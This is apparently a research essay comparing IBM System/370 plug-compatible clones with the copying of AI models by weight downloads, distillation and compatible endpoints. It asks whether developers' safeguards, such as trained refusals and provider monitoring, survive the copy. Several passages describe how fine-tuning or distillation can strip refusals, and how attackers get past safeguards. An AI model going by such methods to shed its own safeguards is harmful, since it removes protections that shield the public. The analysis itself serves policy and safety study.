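# IBM mainframe clones and the copying of AI models: do the developer's safety measures survive the copy?

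## What is copied, and what counts as a safeguard

IBM mainframe clones were large computers that ran IBM System/370 software without changes. Amdahl, Hitachi, Fujitsu and several smaller firms sold them from 1975 to about 2000, and IBM used product design, prices, licences, courts and arbitration to limit them. Companies today copy artificial intelligence (AI) models by taking the file of numbers that makes up a model, training a new model on the old one's answers, or running a service that accepts the same requests.

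When a product is copied, its first developer can lose commercial control, meaning the power to decide who uses the product and at what price. The developer can also lose safety protection, meaning the measures that keep the product from doing certain things at all, such as helping someone make a weapon. IBM fought the clone makers mainly over commercial control. Much of the present worry about AI copies concerns safety protection, so the mainframe history is more relevant to the commercial issue than to the safety one.

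### The IBM machines

IBM announced the six models of System/360 on 7 April 1964, as Oklobdzija recounts in *Computer Organization*. This single family replaced six separate product lines. The fastest model was about fifty times as fast as the slowest, and all ran the same programs. System/370 followed in 1970. It ran System/360 programs with few exceptions and added features including hardware for virtual storage, which gives each user a large memory space regardless of the machine's physical memory.

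One family could span such a range because its designers separated architecture from implementation, which computer makers of the 1950s had treated as one thing. *Architecture of the IBM System/360* (Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks, 1964) uses "architecture" to mean the machine as a programmer sees it: its instructions, registers (small stores inside the processor), data formats, and the result that each operation must give. The implementation is whatever circuitry produces those results. The smallest System/360 model moved data eight bits at a time and the largest moved 64. Every model had sixteen general registers, but depending on the model these sat in ordinary core memory, in a small fast store or in transistors. Five of the six models used microcode, low-level instructions inside the processor that carry out its visible instructions and that the maker can change. The sixth used conventional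 circuits, but a correct program ran the same way on all six models, except for speed.

Amdahl and colleagues defined "compatible" strictly. A valid program that runs on machine A must also run on machine B, provided that B has at least the memory, devices and optional features the program needs, and that the program's logic does not implicitly depend on how long each step takes. IBM made no promises about programs that broke the rules in the manual.

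The manual was the *Principles of Operation*. In the System/370 edition, IBM (1987) called two implementations compatible when programs run on them give the results that a single architecture defines. This definition applies even if another company built one of the machines. IBM wrote the manual mainly for programmers, in enough detail that they could rely on every function, but engineers at rival firms could read it too. In a notice at the front, IBM warned that publication granted no licence under its patents or copyrights, but offered to license its utility patents on "reasonable and nondiscriminatory" terms.

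### Protection inside the mainframe

A mainframe ran many programs at once, often for people who had no reason to trust one another's code. The operating system, which on large IBM machines of the period was chiefly MVS, divided the processor, memory and devices among them. This works only if an ordinary program cannot take over the operating system's job, and Amdahl and colleagues had included a protected supervisor program and tamper-proof storage protection in their design aims.

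The processor therefore had two modes. The operating system ran in supervisor state, where every instruction was valid. Ordinary programs ran in problem state (the "problem" was the user's task), where the instructions that controlled devices, memory protection and the mode itself were invalid. The System/360 manual (IBM, 1967) describes the mechanism. A single bit in the program status word, a 64-bit record of what the processor was doing, marked the mode. If a program in problem state tried one of these privileged instructions, the processor suppressed it and passed control to the operating system. The program could not flip the bit itself, because the instruction that loaded a new status word was also privileged. It could, however, issue a "supervisor call". The processor then saved the old status word, loaded a new one from a fixed place in memory, and continued at an address the operating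 system had chosen beforehand.

Storage protection restricts access to memory. The hardware attaches a four-bit key to each block of memory, 2,048 bytes in the original design, and the running program also has a four-bit key. A program can write to a block only if the two keys match or the program's key is 0. It can read the block under the same condition, or if another bit on the block allows all programs to read it. IBM's *Storage protection* lists key 0 for the supervisor and keys 8 and 9 for ordinary programs in virtual storage. If a program with key 8 tries to write to a block with key 0, the processor blocks the write and interrupts the program. Ordinary programs that share a key are still separated because each has its own virtual storage.

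Both mechanisms are part of the architecture, just as the add instruction is. They protect programs and data from other programs, but they do not limit what the machine's owner may compute, since the owner installs the operating system and through it holds key 0. A safeguard in an AI model, by contrast, often withholds something from the person using it. A clone with perfect storage protection would show that a copy can preserve a protection its buyer wants, but it is harder to establish whether a copy preserves one that its buyer would rather not have.

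### What "plug-compatible" meant

*All About Plug-Compatible Mainframes*, a February 1981 market survey by the research firm Datapro, defined plug-compatible mainframes as machines that could directly run all the application programs and systems software written for the corresponding IBM lines and use the same peripherals, such as disks, tape drives and printers. A firm that sells such machines is a plug-compatible manufacturer, or clone maker.

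The most important requirement is that a clone run IBM's systems software. RCA and Univac built computers in the 1960s that used the System/360 instruction set, but customers could not substitute them for IBM machines because they could not run IBM's systems software or use its peripherals. Amdahl achieved full functional compatibility and delivered its first machine in June 1975. By early 1981, Datapro listed 38 compatible models from eight vendors, in a business worth several billion dollars a year.

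Customers bought clones because they offered the performance of a given IBM model at a lower price, or more performance at the same price. Datapro listed three worries among prospective buyers: incompatibility, weak support, and a vendor that might not survive. It did not list loss of protection between programs separately, though buyers who feared incompatibility may well have had it in mind.

### Three ways to copy a model

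Each AI model discussed here consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples until the model's output is close to what its developer wants. Anyone with the weights, the code and enough computing power can run the model. Everyone else has to use an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a model on the developer's or a host's machines.

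The most complete way to copy a model is to take its weights, which can be theft but is often an ordinary download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Most such releases leave out the training data and the training process, so the recipient gets the finished model without the means to recreate it. A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot recall copies that people already have.

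Recipients can also change a copied model's weights by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The largest models still take substantial hardware and skill to run or retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But even one such actor could remove the safeguards and pass the altered weights on to others.

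The second way is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The copier sends the original model (the "teacher") many questions, records the answers, and adjusts the weights of a "student" model until it gives similar answers. In a richer version, the student is trained on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Gizmodo's *What Is AI Model Distillation?* gives the example of a picture of a motorcycle, to which the teacher assigns 85 per cent for motorcycle, 12 per cent for e-bike, and small probabilities for a donkey and a Muppet. The student learns from these which wrong answers are nearly right. API customers usually get finished text without the full probabilities, so copying from outside mostly means training on written answers.

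Distillation has many legitimate uses. Developers, for example, distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a rival distils a developer's model without permission, which American developers reported several times in 2026. Distillation can also overlap with fine-tuning. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model on the answers of a competitor's model is doing both, and its product derives from both models.

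Imitating the interface copies the least from the original. A compatible endpoint is a service that accepts requests in another developer's API format and answers them with a different model. A customer can switch to it by changing only the address, model name and password in existing software. None of the original model's weights are copied, and the new model may never have been trained on the original's answers.

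None of the three is quite what Amdahl built.

| Kind of copy | What is inside | Behaviour | Form of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-compatible mainframe | New circuits | Same results for every valid program | Same |
| Copied weights | Same numbers | Same, until someone retrains the model | The new host's choice |
| Distilled model | New numbers | Similar, at least on the kinds of question it trained on | Its developer's choice |
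| Compatible endpoint | A different model | Different | Same |

The clone makers could aim for identical results because IBM's manual defined what a correct result was. An AI developer publishes the format of requests, and perhaps the principles it trains for, but no document that defines the right answer to each request. Someone who distils a model therefore has only samples of its behaviour to work from. If the samples leave out a skill such as arithmetic, or the refusal of certain requests, the copier has to supply it or do without.

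### Where the safeguards sit

An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards at training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm. Developers have reason to combine them because, in the tests the update covers, sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. To work out which safeguards a copy keeps, it is useful to sort them by location, because each kind of copying captures what is in some locations but not others.

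Some safeguards are in the weights. The standard example is refusal. The developer trains the model to decline a request for, say, a bioweapon recipe, and that tendency is stored in the same numbers as everything else the model has learned, so a copy of the weights has it too, at least at first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken them even when nobody intends it. Gizmodo reports that refusals do not always carry over to the student model in distillation. That is a fair statement of the concern, but it comes from a popular explainer that gives no measurements.

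Other safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's machines. A provider can watch for a pattern of abuse across many requests and close the account behind it. It can also filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are, or watermark generated images as it sends them. None of this is in the weights, so a person who runs downloaded weights at home runs them without the monitoring, and the original developer has no account to close. According to Tse and colleagues, a developer that releases its weights gives up the power to restrict access, monitor use, and roll a release back. A new host can build its own versions of all these protections, but the host then decides whether to keep them on.

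A typical contractual safeguard is a clause in an API's terms of service that forbids customers to train a competing model on the answers. The clause gives the developer grounds to end the service or sue, but it does not physically prevent the training. The developer can use it only against a party who agreed to the terms and whom the developer can find.

Law can bind people who have not agreed to any terms. One example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on this year's international review of the same name. There is still little law of this kind. The review itself (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remained voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

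### Commercial control and safety protection

A safeguard's location does not show which of the two losses it guards against. An account ban can stop a customer who is planning an attack or one who is training a rival product. The clause against training on a model's answers appears commercial, but a developer may also defend it by arguing that the student model might lack the teacher's refusals. A company that argues against copying usually has both safety and commercial interests, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for the other.

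IBM's concern was more plainly commercial. In O'Reilly's *Case Study*, Brooks called dropping all six older lines at once the boldest decision in the System/360 project, of which he was one of the three architects. By doing so, IBM risked losing customers to rivals whose machines were compatible with those lines. The clones of the 1970s posed the same risk to System/370, and the patent and copyright notice in IBM's manual also protects property. A customer who switched to an Amdahl machine took business from IBM, but did not get a computer that would do something IBM had judged too dangerous to allow.

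An AI model can lose either its commercial protection or its safety protection without losing the other. A developer that releases its weights deliberately gives up most commercial control, but may still care a great deal whether the model keeps refusing harmful requests. A developer that keeps its weights secret may lose customers to a compatible endpoint whose model is at least as careful as its own. So a copy's lower price is not by itself evidence that any safety protection has been lost.

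The question is how far the original developer's controls and safeguards last in a copy of an AI model, and whether the history of the mainframe clones is a good guide to the answer. Each of the following sections covers one kind of evidence: the engineering of the clones and IBM's product record, the legal disputes, the competition cases, field reports of distillation, systems now in use, experiments on copied models, and the contracts and laws that apply today.

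## How Amdahl, Hitachi and Fujitsu reproduced the IBM mainframe

### What IBM published

Besides the *Principles of Operation*, clone makers would need a second manual that IBM published, on the input/output interface. This was the standard connection between the processor and its disks, tape drives and printers, and it let customers move to a larger processor and keep their old devices. IBM released the interface's specification to other manufacturers so that they could attach unusual equipment such as plotters.

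Shigeru Takahashi worked at Hitachi from 1962 to 1980 and was one of the managers who started its clone business. In *プラグコンパティブル・メインフレームの盛衰（1）* ("The rise and fall of plug-compatible mainframes"), Takahashi (2003) writes that the working group that planned System/360 considered from the start that rivals might build plug-compatible products. The group judged that the benefits of a single architecture far outweighed the threat.

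Makers of peripherals were the first to take advantage. Telex began selling compatible tape drives in 1967, and Memorex followed with disk drives a year later. By 1977 rivals were shipping over $500 million of such equipment a year, equal to more than 6 per cent of IBM's total shipments. A tape drive only has to follow the rules of one interface, but a processor has to follow them from the other side and also execute every instruction in the manual correctly.

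### RCA's partial copy

RCA, an American electronics company with about 3 per cent of the computer market, was the first to try a processor. Hitachi was building RCA's computers under licence, and on 20 April 1964, thirteen days after IBM announced System/360, Takahashi visited RCA's computer division in New Jersey to hear about its next series. RCA proposed to hurriedly convert an existing design from six-bit characters to IBM's eight-bit ones. Takahashi told William Lonergan, the new head of product planning, that such a machine could not compete. A few days later Lonergan asked what Hitachi would think of making the series compatible with System/360, and Hitachi agreed at once.

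RCA announced its Spectra 70 computers in December 1964. They matched System/360 for ordinary programs, which run in problem state, but not for the operating system, which runs in supervisor state. A System/360 processor had a single set of general registers, so the operating system switched between programs by saving one program's registers and loading another's. It could do this for any number of programs. RCA's engineers gave each program a separate set of registers in hardware, which made switching faster but limited the machine to four programs at once. Ordinary programs were unaffected because they use whatever registers they have, but IBM's operating system would not run on a Spectra 70. RCA's engineers also insisted on changing the input/output interface, which ended up similar to IBM's but not identical.

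Watts Humphrey, who ran software development at IBM, later recalled that IBM's greatest fear had been that RCA would make its Spectra 70 fully compatible with IBM's machines. IBM could not have stopped RCA from selling such a computer, and it could not have charged RCA's customers for the operating system because it did not yet charge separately for software. Humphrey thought RCA's engineers had not understood why complete compatibility mattered and had given in to the temptation to "improve" IBM's design.

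A customer moving from IBM to RCA therefore had to convert to different systems software. By 1970 RCA was offering "guaranteed conversion", which meant it paid a penalty if the work was not finished as agreed. It left the computer business in September 1971 after losing about $490 million. Critics have blamed its decision to copy IBM, but Takahashi thinks the mistake was copying IBM incompletely. Takahashi is defending his own side's policy, as Hitachi had favoured full compatibility since June 1964, but Humphrey reached the same view from inside IBM. Takahashi also concedes that Spectra 70 sold fairly well. He blames the final collapse on a sales chief who hired many salesmen and gave old models new names and prices just before IBM announced better ones. RCA's failure is therefore poor evidence that partial copies cannot sell.

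RCA's Spectra 70 reproduced only the part of the IBM mainframe that ordinary programs use, so RCA had to provide its own operating system. Similarly, the operator of a compatible endpoint today has to supply the model and any filters or monitoring around it.

### The Amdahl 470V/6

Gene Amdahl, one of the architects of System/360, founded Amdahl Corporation in October 1970. He believed IBM was neglecting the top of the market. IBM designed its circuits for mid-range machines, which brought in most of the money, and then adapted them for large ones. He argued that circuits designed for a large machine from the start could be much faster, and he left when he could not persuade IBM, as Bruce Beebe and Dave Brewer, two of his earliest engineers, recalled in *20,000 Gates and 20 MIPS* (1990), an interview for an Amdahl Corporation publication.

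The new company kept IBM's architecture and changed the implementation. Its chips each held 100 high-speed circuits, an advanced design for the time, and made the machine small. The smaller size made it faster because signals had less distance to travel. The engineers originally aimed for 20 million instructions per second, lowered the target to 12 million, and achieved about three million, by Beebe's estimate, which still put them well ahead of IBM.

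Fujitsu supplied much of the money and many of the engineers. It invested $5 million and in 1972 sent about a dozen engineers to California, where they shared offices with Amdahl's staff. Brewer remembered that they also met separately to work out how they would use the machine in Japan. At Fujitsu's request, Hitachi considered investing another $5 million. The Hitachi factory manager who went to negotiate in April 1972 reported that there was much to learn from the technology, but that Amdahl's financial planning was naive and a delay could bring the company to a halt. The two sides could not agree on terms.

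Amdahl designed its first machine, the 470/6, to compete with IBM's System/370 Model 165. In August 1972, IBM announced the Model 168, which had virtual storage. Programs written for virtual storage use virtual addresses, and the hardware translates each one into a real memory location. An operating system written for virtual storage needs this translation hardware. Without this hardware, the 470/6 would have been a copy of a machine that IBM had already superseded. Datapro's *Amdahl 470 Systems* (1977) recounts that Amdahl added it to the design, which became the 470V/6. Datapro's *Amdahl 470* (1980) places the translation circuits in the storage unit, the part of the processor that controlled every access to main memory.

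The change came on top of serious manufacturing problems. Because nobody can rewire a finished chip, the engineers first built the whole machine out of older, changeable parts to test its logic. Beebe described this simulator as about as long as a freight train. The engineers looked for errors during the week and rewired it at the weekend. Eventually, they needed Monday to Thursday to get it running again. The company also bought equipment and hired workers for an untried method of bonding fine wires before the method was ready. It nearly went out of business in 1974.

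According to Takahashi, Fujitsu had stayed out of Amdahl's management on the principle that Americans should run an American company, but gave this up at the end of 1973. In January 1974, to survive, Amdahl needed emergency loans from Fujitsu and from Amdahl's main venture-capital backer, and had to hand all manufacturing to Fujitsu. Gene Amdahl became chairman, and a new president took over running the company. The company finished the 470V/6 in October 1974 and delivered the first one, to NASA, in June 1975. Brewer thought the original schedule had called for 1973.

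The Amdahl 470V/6 was a very good machine for its price of $3.75 million, the figure given in the Computer History Museum's *Amdahl 470V/6 Computer*. In 1977 Datapro estimated its performance at about twice that of the Model 168 for similar money. The Australian Computer Society's *‘Plug compatible manufacturers’ take on IBM* gives it 40 per cent more power at a price 20 per cent lower. That is 1.75 times the performance per dollar (1.4 divided by 0.8), which is close to Datapro's estimate.

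*470V/7 Functional Specification* (Tobias, 1977), an internal Amdahl document for a later model, uses IBM's *Principles of Operation* and input/output manual as the basic specification and lists only the differences. The machine lacked IBM's feature for running several processors together and added eleven major extensions of Amdahl's own, including longer memory addresses and extra channels for devices.

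RCA had spoiled its copy by adding improvements, but Amdahl made its improvements optional. A new control register held an on/off bit for each of eight features. If a bit was 0, that feature was disabled and the machine followed IBM's rules. Only the operating system could change the bits, because the instruction that loaded the register was privileged. Amdahl could therefore sell improvements to customers who wanted them, and its machines could still run IBM's software for everyone.

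The specification describes what Amdahl intended to build, but the machines customers received did not always match it. Brewer admitted that at the time both Amdahl and IBM shipped machines with design flaws and spent the first year fixing them at customers' sites.

### Hitachi, Fujitsu and the end of the clones

Hitachi and Fujitsu chose IBM's architecture partly because of Japanese industrial policy. In 1971 the government began to remove the trade barriers that had protected its computer makers. To compensate them, it offered 57 billion yen over five years to develop new machines, on condition that the six companies formed a smaller number of groups. According to Takahashi, Hitachi and Fujitsu suited each other. Toshio Ikeda, Fujitsu's head of technology, was convinced that the company could grow only through exports and that exports required IBM compatibility. RCA's withdrawal had just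 freed Hitachi to return to the 1964 policy. On 21 October 1971 the two companies agreed that their new computers would both use the System/370 architecture.

Fujitsu and Hitachi planned four models, the M-160, M-170, M-180 and M-190, and met in January 1972 to divide the work. Takahashi chose the M-170 and M-180 for Hitachi. This relieved Ikeda of Fujitsu, who badly wanted the M-190, which was the Amdahl 470V/6. In return for its investment, Fujitsu got a design to sell in Japan and the job of manufacturing Amdahl's machines.

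A manufacturer could use IBM's architecture without using IBM's operating system. Hitachi had its own system software, VOS, for the M series, which its engineers described in *コンピュータ利用と技術の動向* (1975) ("Trends in computer utilization and technology"). In the United States, however, the point of a Hitachi machine was to run software written for IBM machines.

Hitachi sold there through other companies, first Itel, a leasing firm. In October 1979 the chip maker National Semiconductor set up a subsidiary, National Advanced Systems (NAS), to take over Itel's clone business. NAS built most of its own range, but by early 1981 its largest model, the AS/9000, came from Hitachi. Datapro noted that the AS/9000 had reached customers a full year before IBM's competing 3081. In March 1985, a month after IBM unveiled its next large machines, NAS introduced two Hitachi-made models that it called comparable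 (Los Angeles Times, *Two IBM-compatible computers were unveiled*, 1985).

Prosecutors had meanwhile charged Hitachi with stealing IBM documents, a case covered in a later section, but its mainframe sales continued. By the late 1980s, according to Takahashi, every plug-compatible mainframe on the market came originally from Hitachi or Fujitsu. At the end of the decade Hitachi and an American services company bought NAS and renamed it Hitachi Data Systems. The Australian Computer Society's *The rise and decline of the PCMs* contrasts Amdahl with Hitachi Data Systems, which offered total compatibility and few extras and so could compete only on price.

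The clone makers' advantage was in their circuits, and they lost it in the 1990s. Their fastest machines used bipolar chips, which were quick but expensive. IBM switched to CMOS, the cheaper technology used in ordinary microprocessors, and improved it every year until it matched bipolar performance in 1999, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that Hitachi had been using IBM's CMOS processors in some of its clones, but that IBM refused to license later versions.

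Computerworld's *Mainframe Makers Shift to Service Market* (November 1998) described demand for mainframes as still strong, with IBM getting most of the business. But falling hardware prices left less room for a company that sold only the machine. In 2000 IBM released a new range with a 64-bit architecture, and a rival would have had to pay for a new design to match it. *Is the Mainframe Going Away?* (Orr, 2000) reported that by December Amdahl and Hitachi had both announced they would leave the market.

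### What customers thought of the copies

A complete copy should feel like the original to its users. In 1980, Datapro asked computer users to rate their systems in fourteen categories, and it published the averages in February 1981. The table shows the averages for five categories, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

| | Amdahl | NAS | Control Data | IBM System/370 | IBM 303X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
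| Responses | 44 | 37 | 7 | 732 | 213 |
| Reliability of mainframe | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Effectiveness of maintenance | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Operating system | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ease of conversion | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Overall satisfaction | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Datapro concluded that the clones compared favourably with IBM in all fourteen categories. This is true of Amdahl and roughly true of NAS, but not of Control Data. Control Data sold clones made by IPL Systems, and its users rated their mainframes well below IBM's for reliability. Datapro still told its readers that buyers from Control Data "need have no fears".

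Datapro did not publish a measure of how much individual answers varied. If they typically differed from the average by 0.7 of a point, which is plausible on a four-point scale, chance alone would shift an average of 44 answers by about 0.1 (0.7 divided by the square root of 44) and an average of seven by about 0.26. Amdahl's half-point lead in overall satisfaction is too large to be luck, but NAS's lead of 0.1 could easily be. The Control Data figures are too uncertain to support more than a suspicion.

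The survey also covered only users who chose to reply, a weakness that more answers would not remove. A data-processing manager who had persuaded the company to risk a clone may have been inclined to rate it well, and one who had tried a clone and gone back to IBM would be counted as an IBM user. Many of the System/370 machines were also several years older than the clones.

The survey is still good evidence that dozens of organisations did their daily work on clones and were satisfied, but it is much weaker evidence about rare faults. If a flaw in memory protection had caused trouble at one site in fifty, a random sample of 44 sites would have had a 41 per cent chance of missing it. The survey also had no category for protection, so a respondent who had seen such a flaw could at most have given the machine a lower rating for reliability.

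### Storage protection in the copies

The machine's design is better evidence about storage protection than the survey is. Gene Amdahl knew the mechanism well. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Gene M. Amdahl Papers* lists storage protection among the subjects of patents he held or shared.

If a machine had supervisor state and problem state but no storage protection, an ordinary program could overwrite the status word that the processor loads at a supervisor call, making it point to the program's own code. When the program then issued a supervisor call, the processor would run that code in supervisor state with key 0, which gives access to all of memory. The program would take over the computer without attempting a privileged instruction, so the check on those instructions would not stop it.

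On a protected machine the attack fails at the first step, because that word lies in a block with key 0. The program cannot change the block's key first, because the instruction that does this is privileged. Storage keys and privileged instructions therefore depend on each other.

The keys were still necessary with virtual storage, because MVS placed its own shared code and tables in every user's virtual storage. A user's program therefore had valid addresses for parts of the operating system, and the keys stopped it from writing there. They guarded against accidents as much as attacks, since one faulty program with a wrong address could otherwise have damaged tables that everyone else's work depended on.

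A clone maker could not leave all this out, because IBM's operating system set keys as it handed out memory, and a processor without the necessary instruction would have interrupted it with an error. In principle, a company could have cheated by accepting the keys but never enforcing them. Correct programs would have run normally, because they never write where they should not. Such a machine could have passed the "rigorous benchmark test" that Datapro advised buyers to demand from newer vendors, if the benchmark contained only correct programs.

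But it would not have lasted long in a busy computer centre, where people ran unfinished programs every day. An error that should have stopped only one job would sometimes have stopped them all. The customer would have complained to the clone maker and had good reason to go back to IBM.

The surviving documents are consistent with this. Tobias lists storage protection among the System/370 features that the 470V/7 supported. One of Amdahl's switchable extensions let a single key cover 4,096 bytes, but with the extension off, each key covered 2,048 bytes, as in IBM's original design. Datapro's comparison charts list storage protection as standard on all 38 models, including Cambex's smallest, which ran IBM's other operating systems but not MVS.

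The vendors supplied all the information in those charts. They do not seem to have answered yes to every question, since only five of the 38 models had the feature for running programs from IBM's old 1401 line. But at least nine of the models had not yet reached a customer, so for these "standard" meant only that the vendor promised to include the feature. Datapro did not report testing the protection on any machine, and a chart entry cannot show a design flaw of the kind Brewer described.

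The clone makers kept storage protection because the operating system needed it and their buyers wanted it, whereas a copied AI model can run without its refusals.

The evidence for this history comes largely from people with a stake in it. Takahashi acknowledges that his account, written from memory and press reports, leans towards Hitachi, and he stresses that Fujitsu's part was at least as important. Beebe and Brewer were speaking as Amdahl executives, days before the company announced new products, though they were frank about how close Amdahl had come to failing. The best independent evidence that the clones' protection worked is that government agencies kept buying them. The Australian Computer Society records large sales by Amdahl to Australia's social security department in 1983 and its tax office in 1989. Such customers would have noticed if one user's errors regularly damaged another's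 work, but they would have been much less likely to notice a weakness that only a skilled attacker could find.

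## How IBM changed its machines, software and prices to limit the clones

IBM could do little to stop a competent company from building a processor that followed IBM's published manual. But nearly all buyers outside Japan ran IBM's operating system on these processors, and IBM controlled the system's price, the instructions it used, and access to its source code. IBM's most effective technical moves against the clones relied on the operating system.

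### Charging for software

IBM had feared a complete copy from RCA because IBM did not yet charge separately for its software. Takahashi writes that Watts Humphrey and the committee that studied this danger reported that IBM's only answer to a full clone was to "unbundle" its software, that is, to sell it separately from the hardware.

Suppose IBM charged $100 for a system and needed $20 of that to pay its programmers. A clone maker with the same hardware costs but no programmers could charge $80, and its customers would still get IBM's software. If IBM instead charged $80 for the machine and $20 for the software, the clone maker would lose its price advantage, and IBM would also collect $20 from each of the clone maker's customers.

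IBM announced separate charges for software in June 1969, more than four years after RCA announced its Spectra 70. The clone threat was only one of its reasons, as it was also under antitrust pressure. The basic operating system stayed free at first. The charges mattered more to clone buyers in the late 1970s, when IBM began to put important new functions into separately licensed additions called program products.

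IBM had a good case for charging separately for its software, because it was expensive to write and clone owners would otherwise have used it without paying for it. Unbundling also helped independent software companies, which had struggled to compete with free programs.

### Leases, disks and memory

IBM's first fight with plug-compatible products was over tape and disk drives. *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers* bases its account on the court record of Telex's lawsuit against IBM, which includes IBM's internal reports. Rival tape drives performed as well as IBM's and cost 25 to 50 per cent less. IBM cut its prices in the autumn of 1970, and the rivals cut theirs.

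IBM then changed its leases. Its customers had normally rented by the month and could cancel at 30 days' notice, so they could easily replace an IBM drive with a cheaper one. The Fixed Term Plan of June 1971 offered 8 per cent off for a one-year commitment and 16 per cent off for two years. A month later IBM raised its prices for other products and for maintenance, so most customers paid about the same as before.

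In January 1972 IBM estimated that competitors' sales had fallen by 62 per cent for tape drives and 48 per cent for disk drives. Some of the fall came from customers who were waiting to see what would happen, and the competitors kept announcing better products. When IBM announced a fast disk drive in 1971, it expected competitors to take 12 to 18 months to follow, but they announced double-density disks that August.

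In July 1972 IBM turned to the design of its machines with a program called SMASH. The company moved the disk drive controllers, which pass commands and data between processor and disk, into the processor and changed some of their functions. It hoped that rivals would find this hard to get around. IBM had already made memory difficult to replace. According to an internal report of October 1971, the cabinet layout left little space for interface components, and attaching a rival's memory was "maybe even an impossible task".

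SMASH may have had some engineering merit, because putting a controller inside the processor can save cabinets and cables, although some industry experts expected it to slow the processor down. The reports in the Telex record are mostly about keeping rivals out. A plaintiff picks the most damaging documents, but IBM's own staff wrote these. Of IBM's design changes, this one is the hardest to defend as a benefit to customers.

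Takahashi judges that building the controllers into the processor also had little effect, and sales of compatible peripherals kept growing. Some people inside IBM had feared that the change would encourage competitors to study the memory and the processor itself, which Amdahl was already doing for its own reasons.

### New instructions for the operating system

IBM had more leverage over rival processors than over rival disk drives because it wrote the operating system that the processors ran. In March 1977 it announced the 3033, a large new processor, and MVS/SE, a program product that extended the MVS operating system. The 3033 had microcode for jobs that the operating system did constantly, such as obtaining a lock, which stops two tasks from changing the same data at once. This had taken a series of ordinary instructions, but the 3033 could do it with one new instruction, which MVS/SE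 used.

Amdahl's 470 machines carried out instructions in fixed circuits, so Amdahl could not add new ones by loading new microcode. Datapro wrote in January 1980 that IBM's change had made it difficult to run MVS/SE on the 470s, but that Amdahl had developed a software solution, MVS/SE Assist. Amdahl therefore had this solution within 22 months of IBM shipping the first 3033s in March 1978.

Amdahl's *MVS/SP Assist Release 1.0 Software Logic Manual* (1982) explains how a later version of this solution worked. By then IBM had replaced MVS/SE with MVS/SP, which used more new instructions. When a 470 reached an instruction it lacked, it interrupted the program and passed control to the operating system's error handler, as it would for any faulty program. The handler called a module that checked whether the instruction was one of IBM's new ones. If so, the module did the same job with ordinary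 instructions and returned control to the program. Otherwise, the handler treated the instruction as an error.

IBM had written the original version of this module because many of its own older machines also lacked some of the new instructions. Amdahl replaced it with a version that covered more instructions. Because an interruption takes time, Amdahl's version also overwrote many of the new instructions in memory with ordinary ones, which either did the job or jumped straight to the routine that did, so there was no interruption the next time. MVS/SP would not start on a machine that lacked one group of the new instructions, so Amdahl also supplied a small patch to get around that check.

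Amdahl's software also had to reproduce the protections in the new instructions. Only the operating system was allowed to use the lock instructions, so Amdahl's routine checked the mode and, if the program was in problem state, reported the same error as IBM's hardware would have. Another instruction tested whether a program with a given key could read or write a given address. Amdahl's routine switched to that key, tried a read and then a harmless write, and noted whether the processor's own storage protection stopped either one. IBM had also introduced instructions that let an authorized program in one user's virtual storage call a program in another's, and Amdahl wrote a routine to check the authorization.

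IBM machines with the new instructions made these checks in hardware or microcode, while a 470 made them in Amdahl software that ran with full privileges. An error in that software could therefore have compromised the security of the whole machine. The manual shows that Amdahl meant to preserve the protections, but not how well the code did so.

Moving common functions into microcode did improve IBM's product, since one built-in instruction can be faster than a long series. Better software could also add speed. Amdahl stated that most of its routines were faster than the ones IBM supplied for machines without the new instructions. One IBM instruction fixed a single page of memory in place each time a program used it, while Amdahl's routine fixed as many pages as it could in one go.

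IBM could not rely heavily on this tactic without hurting its own customers, because owners of older IBM machines could not have used a release that ran only on the newest processors. Amdahl's product also ran on some of those older machines. The manual refers readers to IBM's published descriptions of the new instructions, so Amdahl did not have to guess what they did.

Datapro's *Amdahl 580 System* (1982) reports that Amdahl announced MVS/SP Assist on 30 September 1982 for $300 a month. Customers could already run the same IBM release on a 470 by combining the older Amdahl product with IBM's routines, but the new product was faster and easier to install.

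### 370-XA

IBM's largest change to the architecture came with System/370 Extended Architecture, or 370-XA. Addresses in System/370 had 24 bits, so a program could refer to at most 2²⁴ bytes, about 16.8 million. Each user's virtual storage, including the part that MVS occupied, had to fit within that limit. 370-XA lengthened addresses to 31 bits, which raised the limit 128-fold to 2³¹ bytes, about 2.1 billion.

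IBM's manual *System/370 Extended Architecture* lists other additions, including a redesigned input/output system and page protection, which could stop programs from writing to selected pages of virtual storage. A processor without 370-XA could not run the new operating system, MVS/XA, and also lacked page protection.

Amdahl had prepared for this kind of change. When it introduced its 580 series in November 1980, Amdahl (1980) named four ways to keep the machines compatible with whatever IBM did next: modified hardware, microcode, software emulation, and Macrocode, a new layer of programming between the hardware and the operating system. Macrocode let Amdahl add new instructions without rebuilding the circuits or patching MVS.

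The dates below show how long Amdahl took to follow IBM. They come from IBM's manual and from Datapro's reports on Amdahl's machines.

| Date | IBM and Amdahl |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | IBM announces 370-XA. On 27 October Amdahl promises to support it on the 580, the 470V/7 series and the 470V/8 |
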